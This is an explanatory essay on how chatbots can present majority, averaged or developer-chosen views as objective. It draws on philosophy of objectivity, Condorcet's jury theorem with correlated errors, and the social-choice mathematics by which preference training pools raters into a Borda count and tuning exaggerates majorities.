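# When AI presents a majority or averaged view as objective

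## The worry and the ideas behind it

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, and a chatbot is a language model that people converse with. People ask chatbots for facts, but also about matters on which people disagree, such as whether a tax is fair or how strictly to bring up a child. The chatbot often gives a single answer in a calm, impersonal voice. That answer may reflect a majority view, a compromise between several views, or a decision someone at the developer made, and the reader usually can't tell which. The worry is that readers will still take the answer as objective, and that less common views will disappear unnoticed.

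The worry is that readers will mistake what some people believe for objective fact. This can happen when an AI system combines many views into one answer and presents it without an attribution such as "most economists think" or "our company's policy is".

Each of these steps can happen without the others. "Most of the people surveyed oppose the tax" combines many views but still attributes the result to the people surveyed. A developer who writes a rule fixing the model's answer to a question hasn't combined anyone's views, but the answer can sound just as impersonal. A reader who suspects the company of political bias may completely discount an answer that isn't attributed to anyone, while a reader who already believes that machines are more objective than people (a mental shortcut psychologists call the machine heuristic) may trust an answer that openly begins "in my opinion". Researchers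 therefore have to study which group's views chatbots lean towards separately from whether readers notice the leaning or believe the answers too easily.

Some of the harm may occur without the third step. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that institutions can file a fluent AI text as an established interpretation even when every reader knows that a model merely predicts text. If a ministry pastes a chatbot's summary of a public consultation into a policy paper, the paper lacks the objections that the summary left out, whatever the officials thought of the chatbot.

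### One hundred people, three answers

Suppose 100 people rate a policy from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), and 55 answer 2 while 45 answer 7. The majority view is 2. The average is 4.25, which is more than two points away from anyone's rating. A chatbot could base its answer on the majority view, the average, or the full 55-45 split.

| Basis | Result | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 2 | "The policy is a poor one. Its drawbacks outweigh its benefits." |
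| Averaged view | 4.25 | "The policy has real strengths and real weaknesses. A moderate assessment fits it best." |
| Full report | 55 against 45 | "People disagree sharply about the policy. Of 100 raters, 55 gave it a 2 and 45 gave it a 7." |

All three are calm, impersonal and free of loaded words. Someone who saw only the first would think the policy was bad, and someone who saw only the second would think it was middling. Neither would have any reason to suspect that the policy is disputed.

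The two shorter answers also leave out different information. The majority view is 2 whether the split is 55 to 45 or 95 to 5, so it doesn't show the size of the majority. The average is 4.25 for these raters, but it would also be 4.25 if 75 people had answered 4 and 25 had answered 5, so it doesn't distinguish a deep split from near-agreement. If six opponents switch from 2 to 7, the majority view also becomes 7, while the average rises only to 4.55.

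The tally shows the reader that people disagree and roughly how much, but that doesn't mean a chatbot should always give it. A person who asks whether the policy is good has not asked how many people like it. The tally also depends on who the 100 people were and how the question was worded, and it leaves out their reasons. Perhaps the 45 would get a home from the policy and the 55 would pay slightly more tax.

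### How a chatbot comes to have one answer

Developers make a chatbot in roughly three stages, and people's views enter at each. They first train a model to predict text by estimating how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, stress that this stage trains the model to match the data, not the truth, though the two will often coincide where most of the text is right. The second stage is preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters judge possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. The mathematics of this stage determines what happens when raters disagree. The developer also writes down how the model should behave and trains it towards that. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rulebook for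 the models behind ChatGPT as partly a description and partly a target for training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses what it calls a constitution at various stages of training, and Claude generates some of the training data from it.

A written rule may reflect only what one company decided, perhaps after consulting widely, rather than a combination of people's views. OpenAI is fairly open about this. It lists truthfulness and objectivity among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and it contrasts mathematics, which has objective criteria of success, with areas where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". It says that what counts as helpful and safe depends on value judgements, but a user who reads only the finished, even-toned answer doesn't see those judgements.

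### Objectivity, neutrality, balance and accuracy

People often call an answer objective when they mean that it is accurate, neutral or balanced. An answer is accurate if what it states is true. A neutral answer favours no party to a dispute. A balanced answer gives competing positions suitable shares of space, which might be equal or might depend on the evidence or the number of supporters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* separates several things philosophers have meant by objectivity: faithfulness to the facts, the absence of value commitments, freedom from personal bias, and a quality of whole scientific communities and their practices. The core idea is that particular perspectives, values and interests should not determine the result.

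Even in ordinary cases, one of these qualities can be present without another. "Vaccines do not cause autism" is accurate, but it takes a side in a public dispute. A programme that gives a geographer and a believer in a flat earth ten minutes each balances its airtime but misleads its audience about the evidence, a fault known as false balance. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a subject is neutral but not balanced. The averaged answer about the policy probably sounds the most neutral of the three, but it takes the definite position that the policy is middling, which all 100 raters reject.

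Companies can also use these words interchangeably. In October 2025 OpenAI published research on political bias and argued that ChatGPT is useful for exploring ideas only if people trust it to be objective. The news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* pointed out that the company never defined bias and mostly measured behaviour: whether the model expresses political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers a contested topic from one side. Those are tests of neutrality and balance, and a model could pass all of them while being wrong about the facts.

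### The view from nowhere

The idea of an answer that comes from nobody in particular has a serious precedent in philosophy. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979) treated objectivity as a method of understanding, in which a person steps back from their own view and forms a new conception that includes the old view and its relation to the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a room may feel hot to one person and cold to another. Stepping back starts with the thought that something in the room is acting on both their bodies. It also acts on a thermometer, which feels nothing, so its nature can't consist in how it feels to people. The last step is to describe it without mentioning anyone's sensations, as a temperature.

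The phrase "view from nowhere" comes from the title of Nagel's 1986 book, in which he also asked how this detached standpoint can fit together with the personal one each of us has. He did not think that detachment could capture everything. Points of view are part of the world, so a description that leaves them out is incomplete. In the lectures, he warned of "false objectification", where people wrongly believe they have reached a more objective understanding. His own first step towards an objective account of minds was to grasp all human perspectives "without depriving them of their character as perspectives". Bernard Williams made the same point in "A Passion for the Beyond", his review of the book in the *London Review of Books*, where he described the objective account as an account *of* a point of view, given by somebody outside it.

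By that standard, the average of 4.25 is a poor candidate for the view from nowhere, because blending "hot" with "cold" does not produce a temperature. Averaging many people's guesses at a temperature may well land close to the truth, for statistical reasons, but Nagel described a different procedure. Stepping back from the two camps in the policy example would mean describing what each camp sees and why, and reporting "55 against 45" is at least a start. This does not imply that the merit of a policy is just a matter of opinion. Nagel set out to defend the objectivity of ethics in the same lectures.

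Critics of American journalism later used his phrase as an accusation. In a passage that the blogger Gruber (2011) reproduced, the press critic Jay Rosen called the view from nowhere "a bid for trust that advertises the viewlessness of the news producer". Rosen wrote that journalists often place themselves between two extremes and call that position impartial. They also use the view from nowhere to defend themselves against charges of partisan bias and to claim a kind of authority that people with declared positions don't get. Rosen was writing about a way of presenting oneself rather than Nagel's way of understanding, and a reporter can adopt the manner without stepping back from their own view.

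News organizations had a business reason to report in this manner long before Rosen complained about it. The Associated Press supplied the same dispatches to newspapers of every party, and its Washington agent told Congress in 1856 that he kept to facts and left the comments to editors. A company that offers one chatbot to customers of every political persuasion is in much the same position. Anthropic, for example, wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy.

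The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg pointed out that some critics of journalists contradict themselves by blaming the press for failing to be objective while maintaining that objectivity doesn't exist. Critics of chatbots could make the same mistake. They can avoid it by claiming only that a given answer rests on the views of some particular people, and that the reader has no way of knowing this.

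### The illusion of objectivity

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett have made a claim about AI in science that is close to this more modest one. Their paper *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) sorts scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle digests the literature, a Surrogate stands in for human research participants, a Quant analyses data too vast for people, and an Arbiter judges papers and proposals. Much of the appeal is the promise to remove human bias. Messeri and Crockett think this promise invites an "illusion of objectivity", the false belief that an AI tool either has no standpoint or can represent every standpoint. They use "standpoint" to mean a perspective that comes with a person's social position and experience, and that may help the person see things others miss. They argue that AI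 tools carry the standpoints of their training data and their developers.

Readers can make two mistakes about an AI's standpoint. One is to believe that it has none, as when someone reads "the policy is a poor one" as a plain fact. This belief fits Oracles and Arbiters. The other is to believe that it has every standpoint, which fits Surrogates because they are supposed to speak for everybody. Correcting one mistake may not correct the other. A reader who sees "55 against 45" will know that standpoints exist, but could still wrongly assume that the 100 raters cover all of them.

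Messeri and Crockett support the argument by noting that when nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared outlook for an unbiased view from nowhere. The mistake became visible only once people from other backgrounds joined. Philosophers then began to distinguish "weak objectivity", which ignores standpoints, from "strong objectivity", which takes account of them and treats their variety as a strength. Messeri and Crockett fear that relying on a few AI tools would bring back weak objectivity, in what they call a monoculture of knowers.

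The paper presents the illusion as a risk it anticipates. It cites experiments in which people trust AI more on tasks that seem objective, but it does not measure how many scientists believe that AI has no standpoint. It is also about research, not everyday questions to a chatbot. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) extends the worry to the public, arguing that if AI systems become more objective than human judgement, or merely appear so, people may favour the questions and methods that suit the machines, and the range of ideas in public discussion may narrow.

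A simulation offers a limited test of one part of the worry. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) modelled research teams making a series of yes-or-no choices about method, where the value of one choice can depend on the others. A team can change a choice, copy a more successful neighbour, or ask an AI tool. When the tool gave every team the same advice, it helped only if the part of the problem that AI could handle was easy to separate from the rest and the teams used the tool in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's situation helped under a much wider range of conditions. In the model, then, uniform advice can do harm even when it is good. But the simulation covers only sameness of method. It doesn't include standpoints, and it can't show whether anyone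 mistakes the tool for a neutral party.

Devezer and Buzbas (2026), in *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, object that talk of "illusion" treats ordinary features of science as a disorder. They are criticizing a different work with a similar vocabulary, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, whose theme is that scientists in general understand less than they think. They argue that it lumps together fixable problems, structural difficulties and real limits of the mind, and that it mistakes the limits of individuals for failures of the whole system. In their view, simplified models and a plurality of approaches are part of what science is.

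Some of Devezer and Buzbas's argument applies to Messeri and Crockett's concern. Every summary leaves things out, so a short answer about a policy is not defective merely because it is short. It creates an illusion only if the reader believes something false about where the answer came from. The point about individuals and systems applies less well, because it depends on science being spread over many people, and Messeri and Crockett fear that this spread will shrink if everyone relies on the same tools.

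A more direct reply concerns Surrogates. In a later article, *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri warned that simulated participants could lead researchers to believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* calls their critique "correct but incomplete", because it doesn't distinguish models that replace participants from models that help researchers reach more of them. The distinction seems right, but the warning still applies to models that replace participants, the case that matters most here. A researcher who uses a chatbot to help translate a questionnaire for nurses in ten countries can include views that the study would otherwise have missed, whereas one who only asks the chatbot what nurses think hasn't consulted any nurses.

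## When a combined view is a good guide to the truth

Combining many people's judgements is also one of the better ways of finding things out. This is why courts use juries and patients ask for second opinions. If a chatbot's answer reflects what thousands of people have concluded, that may be a good reason to believe it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out the case for majorities in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about whether another is. Condorcet's jury theorem is that, under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and a large enough group is almost certain to. (The number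 of voters has to be odd, to avoid ties.)

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in another 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because the share of correct votes in a group that size is rarely far enough from 60% to fall below half. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, far less often than a single voter picked at random.

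*Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the average of many independent estimates approaches the true value, provided that the errors don't tend to run high or low overall. If a hundred cheap thermometers each err at random, their average reading will be close to the true temperature. But if the factory built them all to read two degrees high, the average will be two degrees high as well.

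The strength of a majority as evidence also depends on its margin, which is left out when only the majority view is reported. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right, but if the votes turn out to be split 8 to 6, the chance falls to 84.5%.

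### When the voters copy each other

Suppose 101 newspapers report on whether a minister took a bribe, and 51 of them reprint the same agency dispatch. Those 51 always form the majority, so the majority is right exactly as often as the agency is, however careful the other 50 papers are. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that newsrooms that want two sources for a story count independent sources rather than publications.

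Partial dependence between voters also makes a majority much less reliable. Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a group is worth with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of just 0.1, who are worth about ten independent voters. At the same correlation, Condorcet's 101 voters are worth about nine. Nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent voters.

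People's errors can be correlated even if they have never met. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may fool all of them. *Jury Theorems* gives a more realistic version of the theorem that allows for this, in which even an enormous group is only about as reliable as its shared evidence. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of five, the majority of a very large jury will be wrong about that often.

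Much of the text that language models learn from is copied. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, reports that removing duplicates cut the initial collection of web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. Some of the duplicates were repeated captures of one website. But this kind of filter looks for identical or nearly identical text, so it will probably miss a press release that a reporter has rewritten. Repetition can also sway a model after training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from sources such as a government and a social media account, and found that repeating the less credible source's claim could make the models favor it. Instructing the models to consider credibility and repetition only partly corrected this.

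A model may learn the truth more easily than errors, even when the truth isn't more common in its training data, because people who are wrong often disagree with each other, while those who are right agree. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this by training small models on contradictory answers. The largest model preferred the correct answer 59% of the time when the errors were random, where chance would be 50%, but the preference disappeared when the errors formed a coherent system. The effect could be stronger in a commercial chatbot, which is vastly larger than these models, but many popular errors are coherent. For example, people who believe a conspiracy theory tend to repeat the same story.

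Checking one chatbot against several others may not catch its errors, because the models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

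*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the dependence directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the formula above makes nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ. The study also relied on a majority view to decide which answers were right, since it checked them against the majority of 100 human annotators, who had often disagreed about the sentences.

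### Facts and values

All of this assumes that there is a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems in their book chapter *Jury Theorems*, which has the same title as the encyclopedia entry. There is clearly a correct answer to whether a bridge can carry a lorry, so if 50 engineers check the design separately and 48 say it can, a driver has good reason to believe them. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer to whether coriander tastes nice. If 48 out of 50 people say it does, that is a fact about the tastes of those 50 people, and the other two have no reason to think they have made a mistake.

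Moral questions are harder, because philosophers disagree about whether they have correct answers. The encyclopedia entry points out that the theorem doesn't require moral truths that hold for everyone everywhere. A standard that a society has already worked out is enough, as long as it doesn't depend on the vote. So the claim that morality is subjective isn't enough reason to dismiss every majority view on a moral question.

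But someone who believes in moral truth still has to show that the voters are independent and more often right than wrong. In a slaveholding society, most free people may have approved of slavery, but they had grown up with the same laws, sermons and economic interests, so their agreement was evidence of their shared upbringing rather than of moral truth. The answers of a chatbot trained on their writings would have had the same weakness.

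Delphi, an early attempt to model moral judgement, had this difficulty. It learned from people's judgements about everyday situations, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes it as a "neural snapshot" of its training data. Delphi treated some groups of people unfairly even when its developers prompted it to assume an ideal society. The developers adopted the American philosopher John Rawls's idea that a moral theory has to balance a description of what people commonly believe against principles of equality and dignity. A larger or more careful survey would improve only the description.

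A majority can also have the authority to make a decision for a group. If a town votes to close a road, the vote is binding even if closing the road is a mistake, because the residents had their say and agreed to be bound by the result. A majority in a chatbot's training data has no such authority, because the people who wrote the text weren't voting.

### Questions with a factual and a moral part

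Most political questions involve both facts and values. Suppose people support the housing policy only if they believe both that it will get the homes built and that the homes are worth the extra tax. The first belief is about a fact, and the second is largely about values. Of 100 people, 35 believe both, 30 believe only that the homes will be built, and 35 believe only that they would be worth the tax.

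| What gets counted | In favour | Against | The combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the homes be built? | 65 | 35 | Yes |
| Are they worth the tax? | 70 | 30 | Yes |
| Should the policy go ahead? | 35 | 65 | No |

A chatbot that combined people's reasons would support the policy, and one that combined their conclusions would oppose it. Both could truthfully claim to follow the majority. *Jury Theorems* compares the two procedures and concludes that the better one depends on what people are good at judging. If they know a lot about building but little about how to weigh a whole policy, their reasons are the better guide.

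That advice works best where every part of the question has a correct answer. For a mixed question, it seems better to answer the parts separately, giving the best evidence on whether the homes will be built and then reporting how people divide on whether they are worth the tax, and why. If a builder's records can settle the factual part, the 65 to 35 split on it doesn't deserve much weight. People who dislike the tax may also be more willing to believe that the homes will never be built. If so, a count of their factual beliefs partly reflects their values.

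### The view from everywhere

Even if a headcount can't settle moral questions, a language model might help with them in another way. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) starts from Rawls's thought experiment, the original position. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill, or in a majority or a minority. Without that knowledge, nobody could tilt the rules in their own favour. Critics replied that people can't really put their identities aside, and that they would lose what experience had taught them if they did.

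Neuman suggests that a language model could avoid this objection. It has no class, sex, nationality or biography, but it has learned from text by and about people of every kind. Rawls's choosers become impartial by forgetting who they are, whereas a model might do so by learning from everyone, which would give it a "view from everywhere" instead of Nagel's view from nowhere. Neuman also notes that an ordinary chatbot has nothing to gain from one policy over another, though an AI agent with its own long-term goals might.

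The paper's abstract describes data comparing people, models trained only to predict text, and finished chatbots on moral dilemmas. The paper itself proposes experiments but reports no results. Researchers would ask a model to choose a policy first with no assigned identity, then as a rich person or a worker, and then without knowing which member of the society it would be. A model that reasons as Rawls proposed should choose much the same policy whichever identity it is given. Researchers would also describe invented groups called Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes and health, and then replace the invented names with familiar ones. If the model's choice changed, it would be responding to the names rather than the circumstances.

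One of the planned comparisons shows a problem with the whole idea. Suppose a policy gives 99 people two units of benefit each and takes 50 units from the poorest person. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 would gain 1.48 units on average and might well accept the policy. Rawls gave priority to the worst off, so his choosers would refuse it. Combining everyone's interests favors the policy, and so would a vote. A model could therefore include every point of view in the society and still recommend sacrificing one person for the rest, which the original position was supposed to prevent.

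Neuman is frank about other problems. Affluent, literate people write more of the text, and outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalized groups. A model that sounds impartial may be repeating the norms of educated professionals, or phrases about fairness that preference training rewarded. Adding the missing voices would mean deciding whether to weight them by population, vulnerability or expertise, and Neuman thinks there is no neutral way to decide. The paper ends up recommending models as advisers that people can correct. As it puts it, "Twenty trillion tokens cannot turn an 'is' into an 'ought.'" (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model learns from.)

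### Haraway, Harding and the model's position

Feminist philosophers objected to this sort of ambition long before chatbots existed. In 1988 Donna Haraway attacked what she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She still wanted faithful accounts of the real world, but thought people could give them only from a particular position and should answer for what they claimed to see from it. Sandra Harding, whose idea of strong objectivity Messeri and Crockett draw on, likewise wanted researchers to examine their own background beliefs.

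Their argument also counts against a view from everywhere, because it requires people in different positions to question and correct each other. A tenant on the housing list may know that the office keeps losing applications, and a taxpayer may know that the last scheme went over budget. They could learn these things from each other in a conversation, but averaging their ratings of the policy would lose both pieces of information. A model can't avoid the problem by ignoring who people are, either. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that when a system interprets social situations, paying too little attention to identity is itself a substantive stance.

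Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, apply this tradition to language models and answer Neuman directly. They want people to discuss a model's position rather than its "bias". Bias means deviation from a standard, so calling something biased always assumes one. The law can supply that standard for a system that decides who gets a loan, but they think nothing supplies it for a chatbot discussing whether a policy is good. Their clearest example is a website that requires users to give their real names. Asking whether its software is biased assumes that somebody knows what a real name is, when the company has taken a position on what counts as one.

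Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the supposed view from everywhere as "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". In their account, a model's position builds up in layers, from the training text through preference training and the company's instructions to the conversation itself. At each layer they distinguish who the makers were, what they intended and what the system does. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, meant to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. So even if the world's writing contained every point of view, a model would learn from a selection made by particular people.

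They consider two objections. The first is that standpoint theory was developed to explain why people doubt marginalized speakers, so it may seem wrong to apply it to corporate software. They reply that the theory can also explain why people believe some speakers too readily. The second is that it may seem odd to give a position to something that has no life and can't answer for its words. They reply only that people treat chatbots as speakers, and that it helps to ask where the speech comes from.

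The C4 example suggests that the concept of bias can't be dropped altogether. The filter failed because it did something its makers hadn't intended, so it deviated from their own standard. A company sets the same kind of standard when it says how its chatbot should behave. The concept of position seems most useful for questions that such a standard leaves open, including whether the standard was a good choice.

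Neuman still needs results from the planned tests, and those results would have to rule out the possibility that the model has only learned to sound fair. Murray-Rust and colleagues would need to show that different investigators examining the same chatbot describe its position in roughly the same way. Otherwise, a reader who wants to challenge the chatbot has little more basis for doing so than before.

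Even if no answer is unbiased, some can be fairer than others, as long as whoever compares them says what they mean by fair. One reasonable test is whether people on each side of a dispute would recognize their own view in the answer. "The policy is a poor one" fails this test for the 45 people who gave the policy a 7. An answer that gives the split, and explains that one group would get homes while the other would pay the tax, could pass it for all 100. That answer isn't neutral either, since somebody chose which 100 people to ask and which reasons to mention. Other tests might favour a different answer. A reader who cares most about the worst off may think that giving both groups equal space is too generous to the taxpayers, but would have to argue for that standard openly.

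## How training turns many judgements into one answer

During preference training, raters disagree about which answers are good, but the developer has to adjust the model towards a single set of scores. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the formulas for doing this amount to a voting rule, even when the designers never meant to choose one. Unlike ordinary majority voting, this rule can pick an answer that most raters like less than one of the alternatives. The next step of training can then make the model almost certain to give an answer that had only a modest lead.

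### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually show raters a question with two possible answers and ask them to pick the better one, rather than mark each answer out of ten. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer a single score predicting how much raters will like it.

The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) is the reward for answer a, the model assumes that

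P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Raters choose response a half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if a's reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimizing the sum of −log P(winner beats loser) over all the comparisons.

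The developer then tunes the language model towards high reward. Write π(y) for the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability before tuning. The aim is to find the π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing, and it grows as the model gives answers it would rarely have given before. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could produce strange text that happens to score highly. Some developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal solution.

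### Why pooled raters amount to a Borda count

The Bradley-Terry model treats raters as sharing one set of preferences and sometimes choosing differently by chance. But raters may also disagree because they have different values, incomes or instructions, and the training data typically records only which answer won. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these unrecorded differences "hidden context". They proved that pooling these raters' choices ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

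The proof is short. Suppose raters have compared every pair of answers equally often, and there are plenty of comparisons. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted win rate against every other answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates add up to its actual ones:

sum of P(a beats c) over all other answers c = sum of the shares of raters who prefer a to c

The right-hand side is a's Borda count divided by the number of raters. If a has a higher reward than b, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a will beat b more than half the time and will do better than b against any third answer. So a's predicted win rates add up to more than b's. Since predicted and actual totals match, a also has the larger Borda count.

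Parts of this result are much older than chatbots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of totals to the mathematician Zermelo, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the link to Borda as established.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a parent asks whether an eight-year-old should have a set bedtime. Answer A recommends the same bedtime every night, B a bedtime with exceptions, and C no set bedtime. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

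| Answer | Points from each of the 60 | Points from each of the 40 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same bedtime every night | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| B: bedtime with exceptions | 1 | 2 | 140 |
| C: no set bedtime | 0 | 1 | 40 |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40. But B wins the Borda count by 140 to 120, because all 100 raters prefer it to C while 40 put A last. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that 42% of raters will choose A over B, when 60% do.

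Whether this is a bad result is debatable. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same proportions, in which five people choose between colours, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over a narrower majority's first choice. B is the only answer here that nobody ranks last, so it is a reasonable compromise. Critics usually complain that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

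C's influence is harder to defend. With only A and B on the list, A wins by 60 to 40, but adding C makes B the winner, even though no rater prefers C to B. A language model usually writes the candidate answers, so the winner may depend on which answers it happened to produce. Reworded copies of an answer can also change the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody still has to decide which answers count as similar.

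Raters can exploit the rule too. If the 60 supporters of A pretended to like B least, A would win with 120 points to C's 100 and B's 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive. To exploit the rule well, though, a rater would need some idea of how the others were voting.

Small changes in how the developer handles the votes can restore the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of answers and discard the margin before they train the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win and here puts A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that preference training follows pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. But with one label per pair, the majority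 in the data is just one person's choice, and a rater picked at random from these 100 would choose B over A 40% of the time.

All these versions leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Preference training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This spares the richer students a little reading but may leave the poorer ones not knowing how they could afford college. Averaging how much each student gains or loses would favour mentioning the grant. No method can reliably recover that average from comparisons alone, because a student who slightly prefers an answer casts the same vote as one who desperately needs it.

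Asking raters more informative questions would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater reveal much more about the mix of preferences than one does. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel. But giving more weight to strong feelings is risky because it would give more influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

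### How tuning exaggerates a majority

The reward model only scores answers. The tuning step sets how often the chatbot gives each one, and it can make the chatbot give the answer favoured by a 60% majority almost every time.

Take the version with just A and B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between their rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At the best solution to the tuning problem, the developer can't gain anything by shifting a little probability from one answer to the other. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for both answers, and rearranging gives

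π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If the model started out giving A and B equally often, the odds of A after tuning are (0.6/0.4) raised to the power 1/β. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reach the same result in Proposition 3.1 of *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. For two answers, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. For A and B, this compares 0.6^10 with 0.4^10, which again gives 98%. They report that published work typically uses penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the tuned model would give the more popular answer if it was equally likely to give either one before tuning.

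| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The result also depends on how often the model gave A before tuning. If it gave A only 10% of the time, it would give A about 87% of the time afterwards with a penalty weight of 0.1.

Tuning exaggerates the lead of the answer with the highest reward, even if that answer would lose a majority vote. If all three bedtime answers are on the list and the model is equally likely to give each one before tuning, it would give B about 95% of the time afterwards. So judgements from the same 100 raters can produce a chatbot that nearly always recommends a strict bedtime or one that nearly always allows exceptions, depending on whether the list included an answer that none of them prefers to B.

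Exaggerating the majority's answer is sometimes useful. If A were the correct answer to a factual question and 60% of raters chose it, a model that answered A 98% of the time would be more reliable than a typical rater, much as Condorcet's theorem would suggest. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used collection, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. But the formula treats differences in values the same way as random error.

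### Training for a wider spread of answers

Slocum and colleagues propose a fix called Soft Preference Learning. The usual penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model's answers close to ones the starting model would have given, and it rewards variety, or entropy. They give the second job its own weight, α, so the formula becomes

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Suppose a model starts out giving answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. Soft Preference Learning with α set to 1 would train it to give A 60% of the time. The ordinary method would do the same with its penalty weight, β, set to 1, but this would tie the model much more tightly to its starting point. If the model had originally given A 10% of the time, the ordinary method with β at 1 would raise this to only 14%, while Soft Preference Learning with α at 1 and β at 0.1 would raise it to about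 55%.

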